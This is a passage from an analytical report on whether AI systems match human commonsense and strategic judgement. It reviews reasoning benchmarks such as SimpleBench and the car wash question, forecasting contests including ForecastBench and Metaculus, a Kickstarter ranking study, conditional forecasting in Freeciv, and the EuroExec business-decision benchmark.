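SimpleBench has more than 200 questions about space, time, social situations and misleading wording. Each question has six options, and a model's score is its average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. The human average is 83.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% in 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% in November 2025. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% as of September 8, 2026. SimpleBench's slogan about human reasoning and frontier models now has the words "Still Surpasses" crossed out.

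That human average comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. With only 225 answers, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way, so the best models are level with these people rather than clearly ahead. But the rise from 42% to 87% in about two years is strong evidence against the present-methods version of the claim, at least for the kind of common sense that multiple-choice questions can test.

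Consistency has improved less than average scores. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, arranged in families of four similar ones. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but on average they handled only 86% of the families without a mistake. In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) identifies GPT-6.2 Astra as the best, at 92.4%.

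Small error rates compound like this for anyone. Someone who is right 97% of the time will get four unrelated questions all right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Most of the prompts also don't test the kind of common sense that matters for strategy. Only 16 of the 544 test everyday physical reasoning, and 73% of the wrong answers came from tasks such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

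A few pictures do test the ability to see what matters. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) shows people standing around a light aircraft in a hangar and asks whether they are visitors or crew. The aircraft's open access panels show that they are crew. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash each chose "visitors" all three times they were shown the picture. Elorian chose this example because the models fail it, so it shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is.

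### Why the short distance wins

The usual explanation for the car wash mistake is that the short distance, a strong surface cue, outweighs the unstated requirement that the car must come too. People usually walk when a place is only 50 metres away, and training text reflects this.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested this on seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. They gave each answer a score:

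score = log(probability of "walk") − log(probability of "drive")

A positive score means that the model favours walking. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that treated the car's presence as essential would score below zero for the car wash at every distance. Instead, its score was roughly

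car wash score = coffee shop score − a constant

Suppose a model scores 8 for a coffee shop 50 metres away, and the constant is 5. Its car wash score is then 8 − 5 = 3, so it favours walking by e³, or about 20 to 1. If the coffee shop score falls to 4 at two kilometres, the car wash score falls to −1 and the model correctly answers "drive", but only because the car wash is far away.

Six of the seven models behaved like this, switching to driving at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, was right at every distance because it had little preference for walking anywhere. Its score for a coffee shop 10 metres away was only 0.9, and the requirement lowered that by about 2.5. Something similar might explain how an old, cheap model got a perfect score in Opper's test.

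A model can therefore give the right answer without taking the requirement into account. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the requirement. For example, someone going to the car wash only to buy a gift card should walk. The table shows how often some of the ten models, and the people who checked the questions, chose the option the requirement calls for.

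| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 points |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 points |

Nine of the ten models had a smaller difference than the raters, though the comparison favours the raters because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed. Every model was more likely to apply a requirement that was absent than to miss one that was present. Clinicians make the same kind of mistake when they overrule a formula too often, seeing "broken legs", or reasons to make an exception, where there are none. The models did not follow this pattern on questions where an object has to be in a certain place. When asked about going across the street to have new tyres fitted,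 they chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

### What longer reasoning and added context change

Chris Hay, an IBM scientist, said the models that failed the car wash question were mostly small or had their "thinking" setting switched off. Horrocks's results partly support this. GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word, with thinking off, and all but GPT-5.4 passed with it on. But DeepSeek R1 once reached the correct answer in its reasoning, then treated the question as a riddle and answered that the user should walk. Horrocks ran each setting only about once, and Opper's repeated runs show how much a single result can depend on chance.

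Instructions to think more carefully did little in Li and colleagues' paired test. The researchers tried three such instructions on four models, including one to list the conditions that the goal depends on. Only one of the 12 combinations of instruction and model reliably helped, by 4 points. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most obvious resource was missing, made DeepSeek R1 31 points more likely to apply a requirement that wasn't there.

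Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about prompting. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, they wrote 1,145 questions that ask for help with something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling an electric car at a petrol station. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. Models often knew the underlying fact when asked about it without the task, and simple prompts greatly improved their scores. However, every question in the set is a trap, so a prompt that made a model treat every request as suspect would also raise its score.

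Extra context can help or hurt. Li and colleagues found that stating the requirement raised scores by up to 16 points among models that had been missing it. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a short prompt that made Claude Sonnet 4.6 reason in set steps produced the right car wash answer in all 100 trials. When the same steps were included in a commercial product's long instructions, the model was right in none of 20 trials with one version and six of 20 with another. The experiment used only one question, but companies usually deploy models with long instructions, so a test without them may overstate how well the model will do at work.

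### From the car wash to strategy

Missing an unstated requirement can ruin a strategic decision. Suppose a board asks an AI system whether to buy a rival for $400 million or build its own factory for $450 million. The rival's largest customer can cancel its contract if the company changes hands. A system that recommends the purchase because it is cheaper makes the car wash mistake, since it overlooks that the deal achieves its purpose only if the customer stays. Wu and colleagues found that models fell into more traps when a question contained more irrelevant numbers, and board papers contain many numbers.

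Everybody knows that a car must be at the car wash to be washed, so the only difficulty is thinking of it. The cancellation clause, however, might be on page 212 of a contract that no director has read, and an agent that reads every page is more likely to find it. A board would also expect the system to spend hours on the question and show its reasoning, which gives both the system and its users more chances to catch a mistake than a one-line answer does.

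People miss such requirements even when they have months to think. BBC News reported in 2014 that France's state railway had ordered new regional trains that were too wide for about 1,300 platforms. The planners had used measurements of newer platforms and overlooked the older, narrower stations. A machine with no special insight could have caught this kind of error by checking every station.

The risk that rivals will exploit these failures is a stronger reason to worry. Wu and colleagues built their set by rewriting questions until a model failed, and they found many that still sounded natural. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how often a model fails in ordinary use, but they show how easily someone who is trying can make it fail. A competitor or an enemy could search for a system's weak points in the same way, and could rehearse against a copy of it thousands of times, which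 is impossible with a human chief executive.

None of these tests involves a choice between conflicting goals, and the questioner always supplies the options, so the scores are weak evidence of whether a system can weigh goals or think of a third option. Strategic game experiments, and trials in which agents run a shop, come closer to such decisions. Testers could also use the paired design and give a system two versions of the same takeover, one with the cancellation clause and one without. If the system advised against both deals, its advice on the first would look prudent, but its advice on the second would show that the clause had made no difference.

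## Forecasting tournaments

A correct reply to a test question is weak evidence of judgement once the answer is on the internet, as happened with the car wash question. Forecasts avoid this problem because no model can have learned the outcome of an event that has not happened yet. Harford observes that human experts and language models are both good at justifying themselves plausibly, and checking the forecasts of either against what happened shows whether there is any skill behind the justification.

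A good forecaster needs some of the abilities that make up commonsense judgement, such as picking out the facts that matter and noticing when a trend is about to break. But someone else usually chooses the question, and the forecaster doesn't have to weigh goals. *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents* also points out that researchers can't rerun a forecast on a live question under the same conditions to find out why it went wrong, because the world keeps changing.

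### The Brier score

The usual measure of a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, a simpler version of the squared-error score in the example of the expert and the chimp:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a strike a probability of 0.8. If the strike happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If it doesn't, the score is 0.64. Lower scores are better. Someone who always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25 every time.

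Forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe. Someone who thinks the chance of the strike is 80% and says so can expect an average of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16. If they exaggerated to 100%, they would score 0 when the strike happened and 1 when it didn't, for a worse average of 0.20.

According to *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), a good score has two components. Calibration means that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. If three of ten threatened strikes go ahead, a forecaster who gave each one a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, where lower is better. A forecaster who gave 60% to five strikes, including the three that went ahead, and 0% to the rest is also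 perfectly calibrated but scores 0.12 because of better resolution.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, a continuing contest that compares AI systems with superforecasters. When it began in 2024, leading models such as GPT-4 Turbo did only about as well as members of the public, and clearly worse than superforecasters. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

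The contest has two kinds of question. Software generates one kind, called dataset questions, from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. These suit machines because answering them mostly means looking up a lot of data and working out how often something has happened before. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, and 17 entries ranked above them by July on an early leaderboard for these questions alone.

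Market questions come from sites where people already bet on or forecast the answer, and often concern one-off events. The institute considers them the better test of humanlike forecasting skill. In July a system from the company Cassi AI became the first identified AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on these questions. Cassi's software breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and filters it for relevance. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning before the system produces a probability.

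On the two kinds of question combined, the difference between Cassi and the superforecasters could easily be due to chance. If they were equally accurate, a gap at least as large would appear 41% of the time. The figures for the best entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were around 15%. Failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none, and the institute says only that its results fit parity better than an AI lead.

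ForecastBench reports its results on a scale where always guessing fifty-fifty scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Harford gives the typical superforecaster's score in autumn 2026 as 68.9, compared with 68.8 for the best specialised AI, 62.8 for an ordinary person and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning. Even the best of these scores is closer to guessing than to perfect foresight, so a strategist who relied on either a superforecaster or a machine would still face many surprises.

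### Objections to the parity claim

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputed the finding within days. In *Not So Fast*, it objected that the institute was comparing constantly improving machines with forecasts that people made in July 2024. The people and machines also answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and in July it promised a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

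Good Judgment also objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. It cites randomised trials in which teams consistently did better than individuals. The benchmark uses the median of many people's forecasts, which removes some of the noise in individual judgements. But forecasters can't learn from a median about a fact that only a colleague has noticed, as they can in a discussion.

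Good Judgment's complaint about the questions bears more directly on strategy. The market questions included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, both of which are close to dataset questions. Good Judgment says its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, where there is little data.

The AI systems may also have been copying market prices. For each question taken from a prediction market, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's price, which works as a probability. A price of 36 cents for a bet that pays a dollar means traders put the chance at about 36%. The institute had itself found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and these prices, where 1 would be perfect.

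In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated what a forecaster would score on market questions by submitting the market price unchanged. Of the 527 entries with enough results to test, 442 did significantly worse than this, and none did demonstrably better after correction for the number of tests. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 on these questions without the price, little better than guessing, and 68.1 with it, compared with 70.9 for copying the price. For most models, then, a high score on market questions mainly reflects other people's judgement.

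Copying market prices is a poor explanation for Cassi's result. In August 2026 Cassi's system scored 76.6 on market questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6, both well above what copying would score. These two entries also came closest to demonstrably beating the market. The superforecasters had seen the prices too, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. Their score on market questions is based on only 57 resolved questions, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that Cassi's system is better.

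The Financial Times compared an AI system with superforecasters and financial markets at predicting the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. Good Judgment says the newspaper tested the system on decisions from November 2024 onwards and took steps to keep later information from it. The system did about as well as the market, and its written reasoning relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters were 30% more accurate than the futures market in 2024 and 2025, according to Good Judgment's *Alternative data*.

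One of Good Judgment's examples is the Fed's September 2025 rate decision. Superforecasters were certain of a cut, while the market-implied chance was in the low 90s and the AI's forecast fluctuated below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, so a forecast of 100% scores 0 and one of 92% scores 0.006, where lower is better. That is a very small advantage for risking being completely wrong. The superforecasters' lead over several years is better evidence, although the Fed makes only about eight such decisions a year.

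The reliance on markets matters more for strategic decisions than for interest rates, because there is no market on whether a particular supplier will leave if a company buys its rival. A system that forecasts well only when it can see market prices would lack its main source of information on such a question.

### Professionals against bots

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest that avoids two of these problems. It recruits ten professional forecasters, known as Pros, to answer current questions, so the human baseline is never out of date. It also hides their forecasts from the AI systems, or bots, until the bots have answered. The organisers pick the ten bots that do best on other questions, combine their forecasts, and compare the result with the Pros' combined forecast.

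On a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability for it. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The bots would score −20 if they gave 41% to outcomes that the Pros gave 50%.

| Contest | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
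|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The bots showed no clear improvement over the first four contests, then nearly caught up with the Pros. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 1, 2026) reported that the Pros led by only 0.26 points per question over the summer. This is like the Pros giving 50% to an outcome to which the bots gave 49.9%. If the teams were equal, chance would produce a lead at least that large about 93% of the time.

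The summer lead is tiny, and the reported probability implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, which gives the last interval in the table. Either the Pros or the bots could therefore be moderately better. But the improvement since 2025 is much larger than that margin and is hard to attribute to luck.

Individual Pros still did better than individual bots. In the summer they took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Metaculus warns that such rankings involve a lot of luck, because with so many participants somebody will do well by chance. Combining forecasts helped the bots, but only up to a point. In the spring, the best single bot trailed the Pros' team by 4.5 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 because the weaker bots lowered its score.

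In the spring contest, the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This is some evidence, at least in forecasting, against the fear that a machine with a good average must make worse individual errors than a person would. It doesn't rule out a rare disaster, which might not show up in 99 questions.

People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament of about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. A bot from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026, behind two people. By late August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares the cups to exhibition matches because they are a less strict test than a head-to-head contest.

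The strongest bots are systems that companies built around language models specifically for forecasting. Metaculus also enters ordinary models, giving them a news summary and a short prompt that tells them to consider how each outcome could happen and to give extra weight to the status quo. One of these simple bots won the contest in early 2025, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026. An importer who asks a chatbot about a strike may therefore get a much worse forecast than the strongest bots' results suggest.

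### Whether good forecasts need judgement

de Neufville, who forecasts professionally and works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026 de Neufville thought they were close. The explanation de Neufville gives is awkward for both sides of the argument about machine judgement: AI systems generally do have worse judgement than people, who learn how things tend to go by living, but forecasting depends on it less than de Neufville had thought.

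People often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long. A bot can do in half an hour the research that would take de Neufville a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's electoral board. A forecaster who has read those results needs less intuition about Ethiopian politics. For another question, the system followed Vatican newsletters to learn the pope's travel plans.

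If de Neufville is right, a machine could predict as well as a superforecaster while remaining weak at what the claim calls commonsense judgement. That weakness would not matter to an importer who only wanted to know the probability of a strike. But research can replace judgement only where there is relevant information to find, and past cases may offer little guidance to a company facing a new kind of competitor or a government facing a new kind of weapon.

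Forecasts of AI progress show that both people and machines can do badly in such conditions. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI published a solution to one in September. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90, where 1 is the worst possible score. People's experience gave them no advantage here, which weakens the reliability version of the claim for the unfamiliar situations where its supporters consider human judgement most valuable.

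### The Kickstarter tournament

Few forecasting contests involve business decisions. For *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) used forecasts about projects on Kickstarter, a website where inventors ask the public for money to make new products. They chose 30 live American technology projects that had launched after every model's training data ended. They published all the forecasts over a weekend in the autumn of 2025, before anyone could know how much each project would raise.

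Everyone worked from the same summaries, each about 500 words long, which described a project's product, team and risks. The summaries left out the project's name, the money raised so far and backers' comments. An AI model wrote them, and the researchers checked that the originals were hard to find with a search engine.

Each of 19 language models compared the 30 projects in pairs, choosing the one it expected to raise more. Each model saw all 435 pairs in both orders, in case it favoured whichever project came first, and so made 870 comparisons. Each project's number of wins determined its rank.

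Between them, 346 managers made the same comparisons, with each manager making three. Hidden text in the summaries helped catch participants who used AI. The researchers also recruited three investors with MBA training, who ranked all 30 projects from printed summaries while on camera, without any technology. Each investor received $400, and the best earned another $400.

The researchers compared each ranking with the real one by calculating a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and around 0 for a random one:

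rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of projects and d is the difference between a project's predicted and actual rank. With four projects, swapping the top two makes the sum of d² equal to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
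| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Most of the GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so the result does not depend on one model scoring well by chance. The lead over the managers is very unlikely to be chance. The lead over the best investor is less certain, since chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. Three investors are also too few to represent the profession. In a second test, which used 26 other projects and had no human participants, the models that had done well mostly did well again, though their correlations were slightly lower.

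Csaszar and colleagues also measured how much money each forecaster's top five picks raised, as a share of what the actual top five projects raised. The managers' combined picks raised 85%, about as much as the better models' picks. The best investor's picks raised 50%, and random picks would have averaged 19%. The managers seem to have been poor at ranking mediocre projects but good at spotting the ones that raised the most.

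However, that measure depends heavily on one project. The most successful project raised about $482,000, which the paper's other figures imply was some 41% of the top five's total. A forecaster who left it out could have captured at most 59%, which probably explains why no score fell between 50% and 83%. Venture investing often works the same way, with one success paying for many failures, but a single success can't show who reliably picks successful projects.

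The products were new and the models could not have copied a market price, so the models' success is hard to reconcile with the view that systems trained on past text can't assess new ventures. Csaszar and colleagues call a typical version of that view the "stochastic parrots" account, in which models only repeat patterns from their training. Felin and Holweg could still reply that judging other people's ideas is easier than coming up with a new one, as the Wright brothers did.

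### What money raised leaves out

Public taste decides how much a Kickstarter project raises. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of text about what people like and buy, so the amount raised may be one of the easiest business outcomes for it to predict. The ranking also doesn't show which projects were good investments, because a project that raises a fortune can still lose money or never deliver its product.

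The forecasters also had no influence on the outcome. When a company buys a rival, the result depends partly on how it then combines the two workforces and keeps the customers. Competitors may also respond by cutting their prices. Csaszar and colleagues say their test left out this later work, competitors' responses and longer time horizons. They present it as a test of evaluating options, and compare Kickstarter to the fruit flies that biologists study because they are convenient.

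The study presented all 30 options in tidy summaries of equal length. A real investment committee has to find the candidates, decide what to ask about them, and notice what a founder has left out. It must also decide what it wants from an investment, which is the payoff judgement. The study supports using a model for the first pass when a committee has already done all this and has 500 proposals to sort, but it gives much less support for using one to decide which business a company should be in.

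### From forecasts to choices

Most tournament questions are about how likely something is, but someone making a decision needs to know how likely it is under each available action. For the importer in the earlier example, moving to the East Coast didn't change the chance of continued strikes. If a very large retailer left, though, the union might become more willing to settle, so the retailer would need two conditional forecasts, one for moving and one for staying.

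Conditional forecasts are hard to score because only one of the conditions comes true. *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts* describes forecasts that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned before the 2020 US election. Forecasters predicted Covid deaths, economic output, share prices and other measures twice, once assuming that Donald Trump won and once assuming that he lost. Trump lost, so nobody can check the forecasts that assumed he won. The difference between the two sets, which is what a voter would want to know, can't be checked either.

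Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. For example, Alexander asks whether the US economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. The answer might be yes because a bad economy in 2026 would turn voters against the Republican president's party and then continue into 2027. In that case, a Democratic win would indicate a bad economy without causing it.

This example, with invented numbers, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be bad or good in 2026, and that the election has no effect on it.

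| Economy in 2026 | Chance that Democrats win | Chance of a bad economy in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 80% | 70% |
| Good | 40% | 20% |

The Democrats win in 60% of cases, and in 32% of cases they win and the economy is bad in 2027. The correct forecast of a bad economy if the Democrats win is therefore 32/60, or 53%. For a Republican win, the same calculation gives 13/40, or about 33%. A voter who took the 20-point difference as the effect of electing Democrats would be completely wrong, although both forecasts are accurate.

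A causal forecast estimates what difference the action itself makes. One way to estimate this is to compare cases that are alike in every other important respect. In the example, the chance of a bad economy in 2027 is 70% if the 2026 economy is bad and 20% if it is good, whoever wins the election. The forecaster can conclude that who wins makes no difference to the 2027 economy.

Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that AI could do this on a large scale. Ten yes-or-no factors, such as whether the country is at war, can combine in 1,024 (2¹⁰) ways. No team of people would want to make a forecast for each combination, but a machine could do it at modest cost. At least one company is already trying something similar, though no study shows how well it works.

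The method still depends on choosing the right factors. A forecaster who forgot the state of the economy in 2026 could include a hundred other factors and get the wrong answer. Including every available factor doesn't work either, because some are consequences of the action. For instance, comparing only cases with the same tax rates would hide any effect that a Democratic win had through taxes. Choosing factors therefore requires the sense of relevance that the frame problem is about, and an accurate record on ordinary questions doesn't show that a system has it.

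### What is known of AI's skill at conditional forecasts

Several companies sell conditional forecasts by AI, but there is little evidence of their quality. Alexander reports that the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand the conditional questions. In November 2026 the experts expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still worse than top superforecasters. They would not guess whether it was better than the average intelligent person.

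This is the weakest point in the case that machines have caught up at forecasting, because these are the forecasts people need to make decisions. However, the evidence comes from one test of older systems and from conversations with a few experts, so much of it is informal.

Researchers have started to use Freeciv, a free computer game in which players build cities, trade and fight wars, to get around the scoring problem. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a test in which a forecaster reads a report on a game in progress and predicts what will happen next. The researchers can continue the game immediately, so nobody has to wait years for the answer. They can also change one thing in a saved game and play both versions, which is impossible with an election.

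The tests had begun by November 2026. A later paper with the same short title, *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), reports conditional forecasts by 24 models. The researchers ran eight games, each with five computer-controlled civilisations, to turn 60, then continued each game from there 1,000 times, up to turn 210. A forecaster gets a report on the first 60 turns, including each civilisation's condition, its relations with the others and a log of events.

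Replaying a game 1,000 times from the same point shows how likely each outcome is. Suppose Rome goes to war with Egypt in 200 of the continuations and loses its capital in 80 of those. The right answer to "If Rome goes to war with Egypt, will it lose its capital?" is 40%, and a forecast of 60% is 20 points too high, however any single game ends. In the real world, a forecaster who said 60% would see only one war and learn very little about how accurate the forecast was.

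The same game can separate conditional from causal forecasts. The researchers could load the save from turn 60, force the war to start, and play another 1,000 times. If Rome lost its capital in only 25% of these games, rather than 40%, the difference might be because Egypt usually attacked when Rome was already weak in the original games. A model that answered 40% to both questions would be right about the conditional one but would overestimate the danger of going to war.

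*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), an earlier study with the same game, concluded that more capable language models made worse forecasts "when it matters most". Trends in its games continue for long stretches, and a model can learn to extend them, but shocks such as wars and conquests occasionally break them. A model that extends a trend with great confidence will be badly wrong when a shock comes. If the result also holds outside the game, a system's record in quiet periods would be a poor guide to how far a government should trust it in a crisis.

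The results may not carry over to the real world, because Freeciv's rules are fixed and its civilisations follow a program. *CivWorldBench* (2026), which tests models on the same game, warns that a high score does not validate policy advice for human societies. Alexander thinks the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts could be similar in the game and in the world, even though the world is harder to predict. Nobody has tested this yet.

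A company with reliable causal forecasts would still have to decide which actions to ask about. De Neufville expects AI to make this easier, because it can explore many alternatives and explain what would make each outcome more or less likely, which would be too slow and expensive for a panel of people. Harford worries about what managers would lose by leaving the work to a machine. Part of the value of a good planning exercise comes from experts and decision-makers thinking together about what might happen. Managers who receive only a list of probabilities may not know which assumption to revisit when something unexpected happens.

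## Business decisions and strategic games under test

A company with good forecasts still has to decide what to do. The most direct evidence that AI systems make these decisions worse than people do comes from *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026). Forty-seven people with business experience in Europe wrote 413 tasks based on cases they had worked on. Each task describes a situation in about 200 words and asks for a plan or recommendation. Its writer also listed five to ten things a good answer should do.

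Six language models answered every task. Two experts graded each answer without knowing which model had written it, and the grading took more than 4,000 hours. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on subject knowledge, fit with local rules and customs, reasoning, communication and practicality. They also marked it against the checklist and ranked all the answers to each task.

An answer counted as solving a task if its average score was at least 3 and it met at least 60% of the checklist. Anthropic's Fable 5 had the highest "Solve Rate", or share of tasks solved, at 56.9%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 51.3%. The other four models solved between 18% and 34% of tasks.

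For 33 of the tasks, the authors also wrote their own answers, which other experts graded blind alongside the models' answers. The authors' Solve Rate was 92.4%, compared with 39.4% for Fable 5 on the same tasks. The comparison uses only these tasks because the best models did worse on them than on the full set.

| Answers to the same 33 tasks | Solve Rate | Checklist met | Average score (1 to 5) | Ranked first |
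|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 92.4% | 94.9% | 4.33 | 74% |
| Fable 5 | 39.4% | 54.8% | 4.04 | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 33.3% | 51.0% | 3.80 | 6% |
| Mistral Large | 13.6% | 36.9% | 3.05 | 2% |

### A memo about Italy

In one task, the chief executive of a German grocery chain with 2,000 stores and annual sales of €12 billion asks for a one-page memo to the supervisory board. The board wants sales to grow by 20% in five years and the operating margin to rise from 6% to 7%, without too much debt. The company could open 300 stores in northern Italy or form a joint venture with an Italian chain that has sales of €2.1 billion. A third option is to spend most of its money on automating and improving its German stores, while trying out 40 leased stores in Italy.

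The model recommended the German plan. It correctly calculated that the 300 stores would cost €1.45 billion, far more than the company could borrow straight away. But both graders failed the memo, giving it 2 and 1 out of 5 for reasoning and crediting it with at most two of the eight checklist items. The memo left out what the Italian trial would add to sales or profit, how much the company would invest each year, and how labour costs would change.

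Some of the omissions look like failures to see what matters. The memo recommends automation without mentioning job losses, although workers elect half of the supervisory board in German companies with more than 2,000 employees. It also dismisses the joint venture as too small to matter. The board wants another €2.4 billion in sales, so a partner with €2.1 billion in sales could supply much of the growth if the company could count those sales as its own. The model wrote that its own plan might fall short on growth, and it gave no figures for at least €500 million of the extra sales.

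Other checklist items are closer to unstated preferences. For example, the chief executive never asks for a yearly breakdown of investment, though a real one who wanted it could ask. All eight items would also hardly fit on one page.

### How much of the gap is real

Arnal and colleagues chose tasks in a way that put the models at a disadvantage. They had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answer each proposed task five times, and rejected the task if the answers met more than 60% of the checklist on average. They did not remove tasks that experts answered badly. After a rejection, task authors rewrote the task, the checklist or both, and they needed about 30 attempts to get a task accepted.

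One rejected task was a strategic decision in which a software company could enter only one European country and could not reverse the choice for three years. The board wanted Germany, the finance chief Portugal, the sales team France and the engineers Spain. The small model met 96% of the checklist, so the task was too easy to include.

The experts also had an advantage because they wrote the checklists for the tasks they answered, so their answers would naturally cover the points on them. An expert who had never seen the checklist would probably score well below 92%, since even the graders agreed only moderately on what made a good answer. The correlation between their rankings implies that two graders would put a pair of answers in the same order about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This disagreement makes any single grade unreliable, but it can't explain the experts' lead,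 because noise averages out over many grades.

The models had no search tools or company files and could not ask questions. Arnal and colleagues all work at Sovrano AI, which may benefit commercially if general-purpose models look inadequate. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since replaced the two best models tested. Anthropic's two entries, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, were 23 points apart on the full set of tasks, so a newer model could change the result a great deal.

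The gap appears smaller on measures that depend less on the checklist. The experts' average score was 4.33, only slightly above Fable 5's 4.04. The rankings are stronger evidence of a gap, because the experts came first in 49 of 66 rankings. Even if the six models' answers were so similar that they counted as one, experts no better than the models would have come first in only about 33. However, the graders had the checklist in front of them, which probably influenced their rankings too.

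A moderate gap could therefore remain, but it would probably be much smaller than the difference between 39% and 92%. A fairer test would give each task to an expert who had not seen the checklist, and let the models search for information and ask questions.

Even that test would measure what experts approve of, which may not be what works. No grader knew how the grocery chain's decision would turn out. Graders using a checklist based on one person's experience can't give credit for a good idea that person never had, and they may prefer plans like the ones they have used. For example, selling the Czech stores to pay for the Italian ones might be better than any of the three options, but it would lose marks for not choosing one of them.

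Graders can also be too generous to AI. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. In a business case that required interpreting messy company data, consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right recommendation than those who worked without it, but graders gave their write-ups higher marks for quality.

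Human graders' bias against machine-written text is unlikely to explain the models' low checklist marks in EuroExec. When Arnal and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, grade all the tasks, it gave Fable 5 credit for 61.0% of the checklist items, compared with 61.9% from the human graders.

### Running a battery company

A business simulation calculates the results of each decision, so it doesn't need graders. Allen and McDonald tested 34 language models on Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use for teaching. The player runs a battery maker for up to eight years. At the start, 80% of sales come from an established type of battery and the rest from a new type. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a limited research budget between the two types.

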